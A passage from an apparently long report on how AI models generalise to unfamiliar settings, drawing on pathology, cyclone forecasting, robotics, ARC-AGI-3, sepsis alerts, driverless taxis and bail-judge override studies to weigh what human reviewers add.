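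Underspecification is a different problem, in which many models may fit the training data equally well but can behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the issue to wide attention. Camelyon17 provides an example. Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. With settings tuned on the training hospitals, the ten versions averaged 98.7% accuracy at those hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. At the fifth hospital they averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

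Testing at the training hospitals would not have identified the better versions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained many more classifiers on Camelyon17 and likewise found that accuracy at the training hospitals didn't correlate with accuracy at either of the other two hospitals. An update to such a tool could therefore change how well it works on a hospital's patients even if the developer's test score stays the same.

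Camelyon17 is an extreme case, though. In most of the other WILDS datasets, scores varied between repeated training runs about as much in familiar settings as in unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also reports a strong correlation between accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar settings. A good score in a familiar setting is usually some evidence of a good score in an unfamiliar one, but it doesn't show how large the drop will be.

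### What changed after WILDS

In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a model trained on the same three hospitals still did worse at hospitals it was not trained on. It scored 96.6% on new squares from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

Developers now start from foundation models, which have already learned from very large collections of slides. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 such models. The study scored how far biological features outweigh hospital-specific ones in what each model has learned, with 1 meaning full robustness. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the stains and correcting for the hospital did not eliminate the drops in performance.

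A newer method trains a finished model further to make it ignore differences in stain and scanner. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this raised the robustness score of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, and most ended up near 0.9. Accuracy at telling tissue classes apart hardly changed. This is progress on the weakness that Camelyon17 exposed, but a hospital would still need to measure a model's error rate, because the robustness score doesn't measure it.

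### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In the hospital tests, the new slides showed the same disease with a different appearance. A harder test is to have a model predict something more extreme than anything it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing the strongest storms from a weather model's training data.

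The model, FourCastNet, learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and repeats the step to forecast further. The researchers trained several versions on weather from 1979 to 2015:

- **Full** had all the data.
- **No strong storms** lacked every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out about a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above.
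- **Random removal** lacked a quarter of the data too, but kept the strong storms.
- **Two regional versions** lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained each version five times from different starting values, making 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The model trained without strong storms could not forecast them. When Hurricane Lee intensified in 2023, its winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. The version trained on all the data predicted this about a day late, and almost all of its forecasts reached Category 5. Every forecast from the version without strong storms began with Lee weakening, and in none did the pressure fall to 980 hectopascals within five days (Category 5 begins below 970 in this dataset). The version with data removed at random did about as well as the full one, so the failure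 wasn't caused by having a quarter less data.

A forecaster would have had little warning of this. The version trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the full version did. Its forecasts for Lee showed a plausible, moderate hurricane. Checking the physics wouldn't have helped much either, because forecasts from both versions broke the balance between wind and pressure found in real cyclones to about the same degree near the storm's centre.

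Some knowledge did carry over between ocean basins. The versions trained without strong storms from one basin, but with strong storms from others, forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin performed about as well as the version trained on the full data.

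By contrast, strong storms from outside the tropics did not help the model, although the training data still held plenty of them with pressures just as low. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a physical difference between the storms. Heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive the others. A model can apparently transfer what it learned to a new place if the same process is at work there, but having seen the same pressure in a different kind of storm isn't enough.

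The experiment covers one type of extreme weather and one fairly old model, chosen partly because it took little compute to train. Sun and colleagues expect current models to share the limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether such models can produce events more extreme than those they trained on. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that newer operational models improve cyclone forecasts in several respects. This is compatible with the experiment, in which the full version also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well.

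### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Koh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learning-based robotics had "not convincingly addressed" distribution shift and might have made it worse. Homes are a demanding test because every kitchen has a different layout and different objects.

Five years later, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model *π0.5* (2025) could control a wheeled robot with arms to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The jobs had many stages and took 10 to 15 minutes. The company says no end-to-end learned system had done this before in entirely new homes.

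The training data were unusually varied. They included recordings of the robot itself, data from other robots, spoken instructions, examples of splitting a job into smaller steps, and material from the web. The company's experiments indicate that the model needed this mixture to generalise well. In 2026 the company presented a successor, π0.7, as a "steerable generalist" with emergent capabilities, in a paper cited by *Z-1* (2026), which is about training similar robot models.

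A robot that can clean a new kitchen shows that learned models can work outside the environments they were trained in. Whether someone has to watch it depends on how often it fails in a new home and how badly. A success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are, because it counts a dropped spoon and a pan left on a lit hob as one failure each.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes what is probably the test furthest from any familiar setting. The test consists of small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they must work out both by acting and watching what changes. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

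Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard and doesn't imply that a typical person can solve all of them.

The foundation scores AIs on efficiency. For each level, it divides a human baseline number of moves by the AI's number and squares the result, so an AI that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 private, which it deliberately made different from the public ones.

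When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a human, so even the least efficient completion of a level earns about 4%. A model that averages 0.5% must therefore have failed to complete the great majority of levels.

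By November 2026, newer models scored far higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results verified by ARC Prize and quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

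A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently, on average, as the human baseline. A score of 70.3% could mean completing every level with about 19% more moves than the baseline, or being very efficient on most levels and failing the rest. The difference would matter to a supervisor, who would have to step in when a model fails a level but could wait when it only needs more moves.

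The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the surrounding software can matter, and the effect on a single game can be even larger. In the foundation's early testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself on a variant of one game, and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. So a result with one setup may not apply to the same model in a different product.

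High scores on such tests can also come partly from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions. Its prompt for Google's Gemini 3 never mentioned the test or explained which number stood for which colour, but the model's written reasoning used the correct colours. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions without seeing the private ones. Keeping puzzles private also becomes less effective with repeated testing. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that about 10,000 evaluations over four years led the designers to suspect that competitors had overfitted to the first version's private set.

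The third version is harder to exploit in this way because its private games differ so much from the public ones. Some practice effect is still possible, but a model that solves games it has never seen, without instructions, seems able to generalise. Scores on the previous version also rose quickly, from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) to 95.8% for Astra in November 2026 (ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz). An oversight plan based on a benchmark result even a year old may be designed around a weakness that current models no longer have.

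### From the benchmark to the ward

The blanket claim that models cannot generalise is therefore no longer true, and safety plans shouldn't rely on it. A defensible version has to specify the model, the change in setting and the size of the drop in performance. The tissue classifier trained on data from three hospitals did fail at a fifth, and the weather model did miss storms outside the range of its training data. In both cases, the training data included nothing close enough to the new cases. Held-out tests are very good at establishing this kind of failure, because the researchers control which data the model is trained on.

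Real deployments usually change several things at once. A new hospital may have different scanners, older patients and different rules about whom to scan. On one WILDS dataset, models classified land use from satellite images about equally well across world regions, but a gap between regions appeared when researchers tested them on images from later years. The researchers would have missed this gap if they had tested each change separately.

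Benchmarks also tend to simplify how common each kind of case is. Half of the squares in Camelyon17 contain tumour. If only 10 in 1,000 did, and the model was right 70% of the time on both tumour and healthy squares, it would flag 7 of the 10 tumour squares and 297 of the 990 healthy ones. Despite the model's 70% accuracy, about 98% of the flags a pathologist checked would be false alarms.

These benchmarks also don't include a reviewer. The reviewer in the previous section's table caught 40% of errors and wrongly changed 3% of correct outputs. At those rates, a reviewer would barely change the number of errors at the Camelyon17 training hospitals, but would cut it from 297 to about 199 per 1,000 squares at the fifth hospital. Testing the model alone can't show whether a reviewer would catch the same share of errors in both places.

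A hospital might try to reduce its review workload by having the model refer only the cases where its confidence is low. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which this improved accuracy under distribution shift, but also evidence that a model's confidence drifts over time and that the share of cases it refers is hard to keep at the intended level in a new setting. If a hospital plans for its pathologists to see the most doubtful 10% of slides, the model could refer far more than they can read, or refer too few and make confident errors on the rest.

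## Field evidence: deployed models at new sites and in new conditions

A hospital can avoid much of this guesswork with external validation, which tests the finished model on patients whose data were not used to build it.

Researchers have less control in a field study than in a benchmark. The vendor has already sold the model, the patients are real, and if accuracy drops, the researchers have to infer the reason from whatever the hospital recorded. But the study gives them an error rate for a product that people use.

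### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

In Epic's own tests at three sites, its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65.

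*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2021), the best-known outside test, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients at the usual alert settings. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each real one.

Part of the problem was probably that the model counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Prescribing antibiotics, like ordering a lactate test, shows that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

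Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this problem. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the critical study.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to score.

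| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

These AUCs roughly match or exceed Epic's own figures for the new version (0.83 to 0.86). The four systems also kept calculating the old version's scores in the background, so the two versions could be compared on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's was higher at every site.

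The alert threshold did not transfer, however. A threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory each caught 60% of cases, even though both sites ran the same product. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

The last column of the table comes from a restriction that Epic recommends. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, those patients made up 30% of all cases. Catching 60% of the other 70% means catching about 42% of the total.

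A high AUC didn't guarantee useful alerts either. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts were more often right in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Staff would have to look at 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

The same model can seem accurate or inaccurate depending on how its performance is measured. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version of a sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, and 0.62 when every score counted separately. By the second measure, there were roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse who dismissed every alert would therefore be right 96% of the time but miss every case of sepsis that the model correctly flagged.

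### One diagnosis, five trials

The sepsis model was less accurate when used outside the organization that developed it. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, examined a case in which almost all accuracy was lost in the new setting.

The data came from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients in total. The models used 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model gets right, and guessing scores 0.50.

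| Patients used for the test | Average score | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Most of the drop in the model's score came from overfitting, although readers often cite the study as proof that medical models fail in new settings. The score fell by 18 points in total, and 12 of those points were lost within the model's own trial, because the model had memorised chance patterns in its training data. Two of the trials had fewer patients than the model had inputs, and the models had learned little that would apply to another trial.

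Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' failure across trials. The patients may have differed too much, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another older adults. The trials may also have differed in small ways that no model trained on a single trial could learn. Or the data may have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances.

The study is good evidence that these models failed, but it can't show whether psychiatrists would have done better, because no psychiatrists made predictions in it. This last explanation gives some reason to think they might have, since a psychiatrist may well know that a patient is homeless or has a family in crisis.

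### The person holding the probe

A new site also has new people, some of whom produce the model's input. In an ultrasound examination, the operator moves a probe over the patient and chooses which image to give the software.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, describe an experiment by Edström and colleagues that isolated this effect. Twenty operators used the same commercial AI tool to examine the same five patients, each with a thyroid lump. One lump was malignant. The AI's accuracy averaged 71% but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe.

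With only five patients, a single difficult lump can move an operator's result by 20 points. Calling every lump benign would have been right for four of the five. But the patients were the same each time, so differences between them can't explain the range. The AI also did little to help the operators, whose recommendations on whether to take a biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw its answer and 69.2% afterwards.

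A radiologist who reviews a case later may not be an independent check on the AI, because if the operator captures a poor image, both work from that same image. If a hospital validates such a tool with only its two best operators, the measured accuracy may not hold for other operators.

Equipment can have a similar effect. Li and Wang also describe Assaad and colleagues' test of a model that reads slides of thyroid cells. Its AUC was 0.978 on laboratory scanner images of 100 slides and 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same slides. Training with more varied colours raised the smartphone AUC to 0.960. The cause was unusually easy to find because the slides hadn't changed.

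Some medical models do perform well on new groups of patients. One in the same review was trained on ultrasound images from 1,531 patients to distinguish a type of thyroid cancer from a similar benign tumour. The project covered 31 hospitals. In three outside groups of 516, 180 and 206 patients, the model's AUC was 0.82, 0.85 and 0.84. However, these patients had all undergone surgery, so the result may not apply to the many people whose lumps are not removed.

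There is less evidence on large models that handle both images and text. One such model, ThyGPT, raised doctors' AUC from 0.81 to 0.91 in a study with data on 59,406 patients from nine hospitals. The study used past cases, and Li and Wang point to another review that found less impressive results for large image-and-text models in general. Because ThyGPT is specialised, its result isn't evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

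### Hurricane tracks

Weather forecasting is the clearest success. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center predicts where the storm's centre will be at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct the storm's actual path and measure how far off each forecast was. They score the computer models on the same storms in the same way.

They also correct for easy seasons by comparing each forecast with a simple baseline, which knows the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved but nothing about today's atmosphere. If the baseline's average error is *e*_b and the forecast's is *e*_f, then

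skill = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

The centre's two-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 had a skill of 72%, meaning they were off by 28 miles for every 100 miles the baseline was off.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that Google DeepMind's model, in its first season of use at the centre, slightly beat the official Atlantic forecasts at up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from two to five days ahead.

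The lead grew in 2026. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the Florida television station Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. The results run through September 6 and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. For scale, the centre's average five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles (300 km).

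Some of the growth may reflect where the storms were. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports that a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, gave the Atlantic a quiet season and the Pacific a busy one. The model had already done best in the Pacific. Still, the model passed a fair test of generalisation, because the season was unusual.

Google DeepMind trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026). Most of a new season's storms resemble something in that archive, whereas the Category 5 hurricanes in the experiment that withheld all strong storms from training did not resemble the storms in the training data.

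Forecasters see the models' predictions, including DeepMind's, before they issue the official forecasts. On storm tracks in 2026, they would have done better by copying the best model.

Forecasters accept some of that loss on purpose, because a model's forecast can swing back and forth every few hours, and officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its predicted track jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

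The experts have also done at least as well as the models at forecasting storm strength, where mistakes are among the most dangerous. In 2025 they predicted sudden strengthening better than the models did, and in 2026 DeepMind's model only matched them on intensity.

Not every AI model succeeds at weather forecasting, either. The European weather agency, ECMWF, runs its own model. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the model as substantially better than the agency's physics model at predicting storm tracks, but notes that it tends to underestimate storm strength. Local 10 rates its intensity forecasts as worse than a simple average of past storms. In August 2026 the agency introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three when applied to the 2025 storms. The flaw was easy to see because it showed up within days in every storm.

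### Driverless taxis in new cities

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started in Austin in 2024. Each move tests the system on different streets and among different drivers.

By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, whoever was at fault:

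| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. It had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

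The third column is the best evidence that the system generalises. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly lower than in Phoenix, where it has driven longest. The rate for human drivers varies much more between cities, so the percentages in the last column depend heavily on how often human drivers crash in each city.

These are Waymo's own figures, and the company adjusts the human crash rate it compares them with. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. It also weights that rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

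The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own count of crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction is 68%.

The institute's results vary more by city. Waymo had 76% fewer of these crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little by then. Most of the large gap between the institute's San Francisco figure and Waymo's own probably comes from the institute counting minor crashes as well as injuries.

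The evidence also covers only some driving conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's dataset travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. NetChoice, an industry lobby group, counts 11 American cities with Waymo service, but the crash comparison covers only five. Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles in the other cities for a comparison, so the evidence is weakest in the cities where the service is newest.

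A low crash rate can also hide a fault that seldom causes a crash. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle one situation worse than almost any of them would. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software twice, first because cars had hit gates and chains at low speed, and later because they had driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

### How often the cars ask for help

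When a car with nobody at the wheel meets something unusual, it can request help from a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and may, for example, suggest a lane. This avoids the boredom of watching a car that rarely fails, which played a part in Uber's fatal test crash in 2018, but it works only if the car detects when it needs help.

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They give the cars guidance but don't steer them. Only a special US team that deals with crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

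How often self-driving cars need help from remote staff is not public. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office.

Waymo's staffing figures do put an upper limit on human help per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time. If each worker helps one car at a time, workers can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride. That could mean a brief question on every ride, or 18 minutes of help on one ride in ten, which would imply very different degrees of independence for the cars.

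The companies also told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If the senator's office is right, remote staff can introduce errors as well as prevent them, like the radiologist who turns a correct reading into a wrong one.

Waymo's safety record therefore depends on both the cars and the remote staff. It shows that a system can drive safely without a person watching every mile, but not how safely the cars would drive if the staff didn't respond to their requests for help.

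### Why some models travel better

Hurricane forecasting and driverless taxis share several features that the medical failures lacked, including large and varied datasets. DeepMind had thousands of storms from around the world, while the smallest schizophrenia trial had 99 patients. More data isn't always enough, though. When Chekroud and colleagues trained on four trials instead of one, the average score stayed at 0.54.

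Quick feedback also helps developers correct a model. Forecasters can check a five-day hurricane forecast within five days, so the European agency could measure its model's bias and write a correction. Epic, by contrast, took four years to replace its first sepsis model, and many hospitals kept using the old version after that.

It also helps to measure the same thing everywhere. A storm's position can be plotted on a map, but sepsis has no such simple test. The definition that Wong and colleagues used depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and took samples, so two hospitals with identical patients but different testing and prescribing habits would record different numbers of cases.

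Waymo also has the advantage of choosing where to operate. It can map a city first and keep its cars off roads they can't handle, but an emergency department has to treat whoever arrives. A hospital could still limit when it uses a model, for instance by not relying on the sepsis score in the first hour if there is no blood count, but its staff would then have to assess those patients without it.

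These cases differ in too many ways to tell which factor matters most. The two versions of the sepsis model come closest to a controlled comparison, since they scored the same patients at the same hospitals. The newer version did better at every hospital, so design and local tuning can improve a model's performance considerably even where feedback is slow and the outcome is hard to define.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition were regular cues and prompt, clear feedback. Hurricane forecasters have both, and so do the models they compete with. A psychiatrist predicting how a patient will respond to a drug has little of either. So the fields in which models fail at new sites may often be ones in which experts' intuition is also poor, and a hospital can't assume that the expert will make up for the model's failures there.

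### Missing results and changing practice

Published validations are a biased sample of how deployed models perform. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals often introduce prediction tools without testing them locally, and a hospital that switches off a bad one has little reason to publish a paper about it. Evidence on driverless cars has the same gap. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo, which has the best-documented safety record, may also have the best one.

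It is also hard in field studies to separate a model's accuracy from its effects on the people who use it. For example, a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to take a blood sample and order antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they can help cause the alert to be counted as correct. But if the antibiotics work before any organ is damaged, the alert is counted as a false alarm. Hospitals face the same problem each time they check a model for drift after launch.

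Wong and colleagues had some protection against this problem, because the rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version arrived and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. But the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the researchers couldn't run both versions silently.

They also didn't measure whether the new model saved lives. It could have flagged patients hours early without changing anything if the staff had already noticed them or had stopped reading the alerts. To find out, researchers would need a record of what the staff decided in each case and what happened to the patients when the staff disagreed with the model.

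## Decision records: what experts' overrides add and cost

Many American courts keep records of this kind. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, often with a recommendation based on a risk score. The court records the score, the decision and whether released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. Judges override the recommendations often enough for researchers to study whether the overrides help.

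### The outcomes nobody sees

These records are missing many outcomes. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes, or labels, enter the data.

Suppose a formula recommends releasing 100 defendants, but a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 released, 8 reoffend. The judge's overrides were excellent if all 20 detained defendants would have reoffended, but if none would have, the judge jailed 20 people needlessly. The court's records would look the same either way, and adding more cases from the same judge wouldn't show which was true.

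Researchers can get around this when a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, such as by who is on shift. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's cases can supply some of the data missing from a strict judge's cases.

Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 12 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 10 reoffend. Researchers can use a formula to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain instead, and they can check the result because they know which of the 90 reoffended. If 5 of those 10 did, the remaining 80 include 7 reoffenders, 3 fewer than among the strict judge's 80.

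Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this kind of comparison to test a machine-learning model against bail judges. In one simulation, the model's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

That compares judges with a model deciding alone, so it doesn't show whether a judge who has seen a score can improve on it, which is the question for human oversight. The scores courts actually use leave plenty of room for improvement. In a review of six pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite in *Man and Machine*, AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

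### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

An override can reflect a judge's leniency as well as their skill at predicting. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

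1. Take a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants. Line up all defendants by risk score and have the algorithm release the 80% with the lowest scores.
2. Estimate how many of those people would miss court or be arrested again. Some were detained, so the researchers looked at how misconduct varied between judges who released more and fewer of them, and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone.
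3. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from the judge's actual rate. A positive result means the judge's overrides made predictions worse.

The random assignment made it possible to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Without it, the data were compatible with any share from 0% to 98%. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

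The paper also reports that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This follows from the researchers' estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everyone, which is lower than the rate of about 15.9% among those they did release. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%.

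But that figure is very uncertain. Given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the detained group's rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 20%, so the judges may have detained riskier people after all. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer, because it held when the researchers changed the extrapolation method, counted only violent crimes, or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

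### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. That is only about six people, and given the margin of error, the true number could be anywhere from none to about 13. But skill did seem to persist, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

To see what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided all 62 into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the high-skill group probably includes some who did slightly worse. High-skill judges still lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

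Experience didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, nor did a law degree, political affiliation or how often the judge overrode the score. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This was the only clear difference among the many traits tested, so it could easily be due to chance.

Both groups used the information in the score in nearly the same way. The differences came from what they did with everything else:

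- **Weak clues:** low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither said much about risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim, which did.
- **Recent shocks:** after a hearing in which a different defendant was accused of a serious violent crime committed while on release, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rate hardly moved.
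- **Conditions of release:** low-skill judges relied more on cash bail, while high-skill judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

Most judges predicted worse with side information, though some predicted better. The low-skill judges had the same reports as the others and would have predicted better by ignoring much of what was in them.

This is a narrow test of intuition. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and took place by video. Their decisions therefore drew little on what an experienced judge might learn from questioning a defendant face to face.

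Letting only the best judges override the score would require identifying them, which is hard. The judges averaged about 600 cases and roughly 110 overrides each, yet the researchers still considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. If a hospital's radiologists each overrode a tool twice a month, it would take more than four years to collect 110 overrides per radiologist.

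### A trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment, rather than relying on the way courts happen to assign judges at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this as, to their knowledge, the first real-world randomised trial of such scores. The score uses age, criminal history and the current charge, and it came with a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail.

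*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial, comparing the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone.

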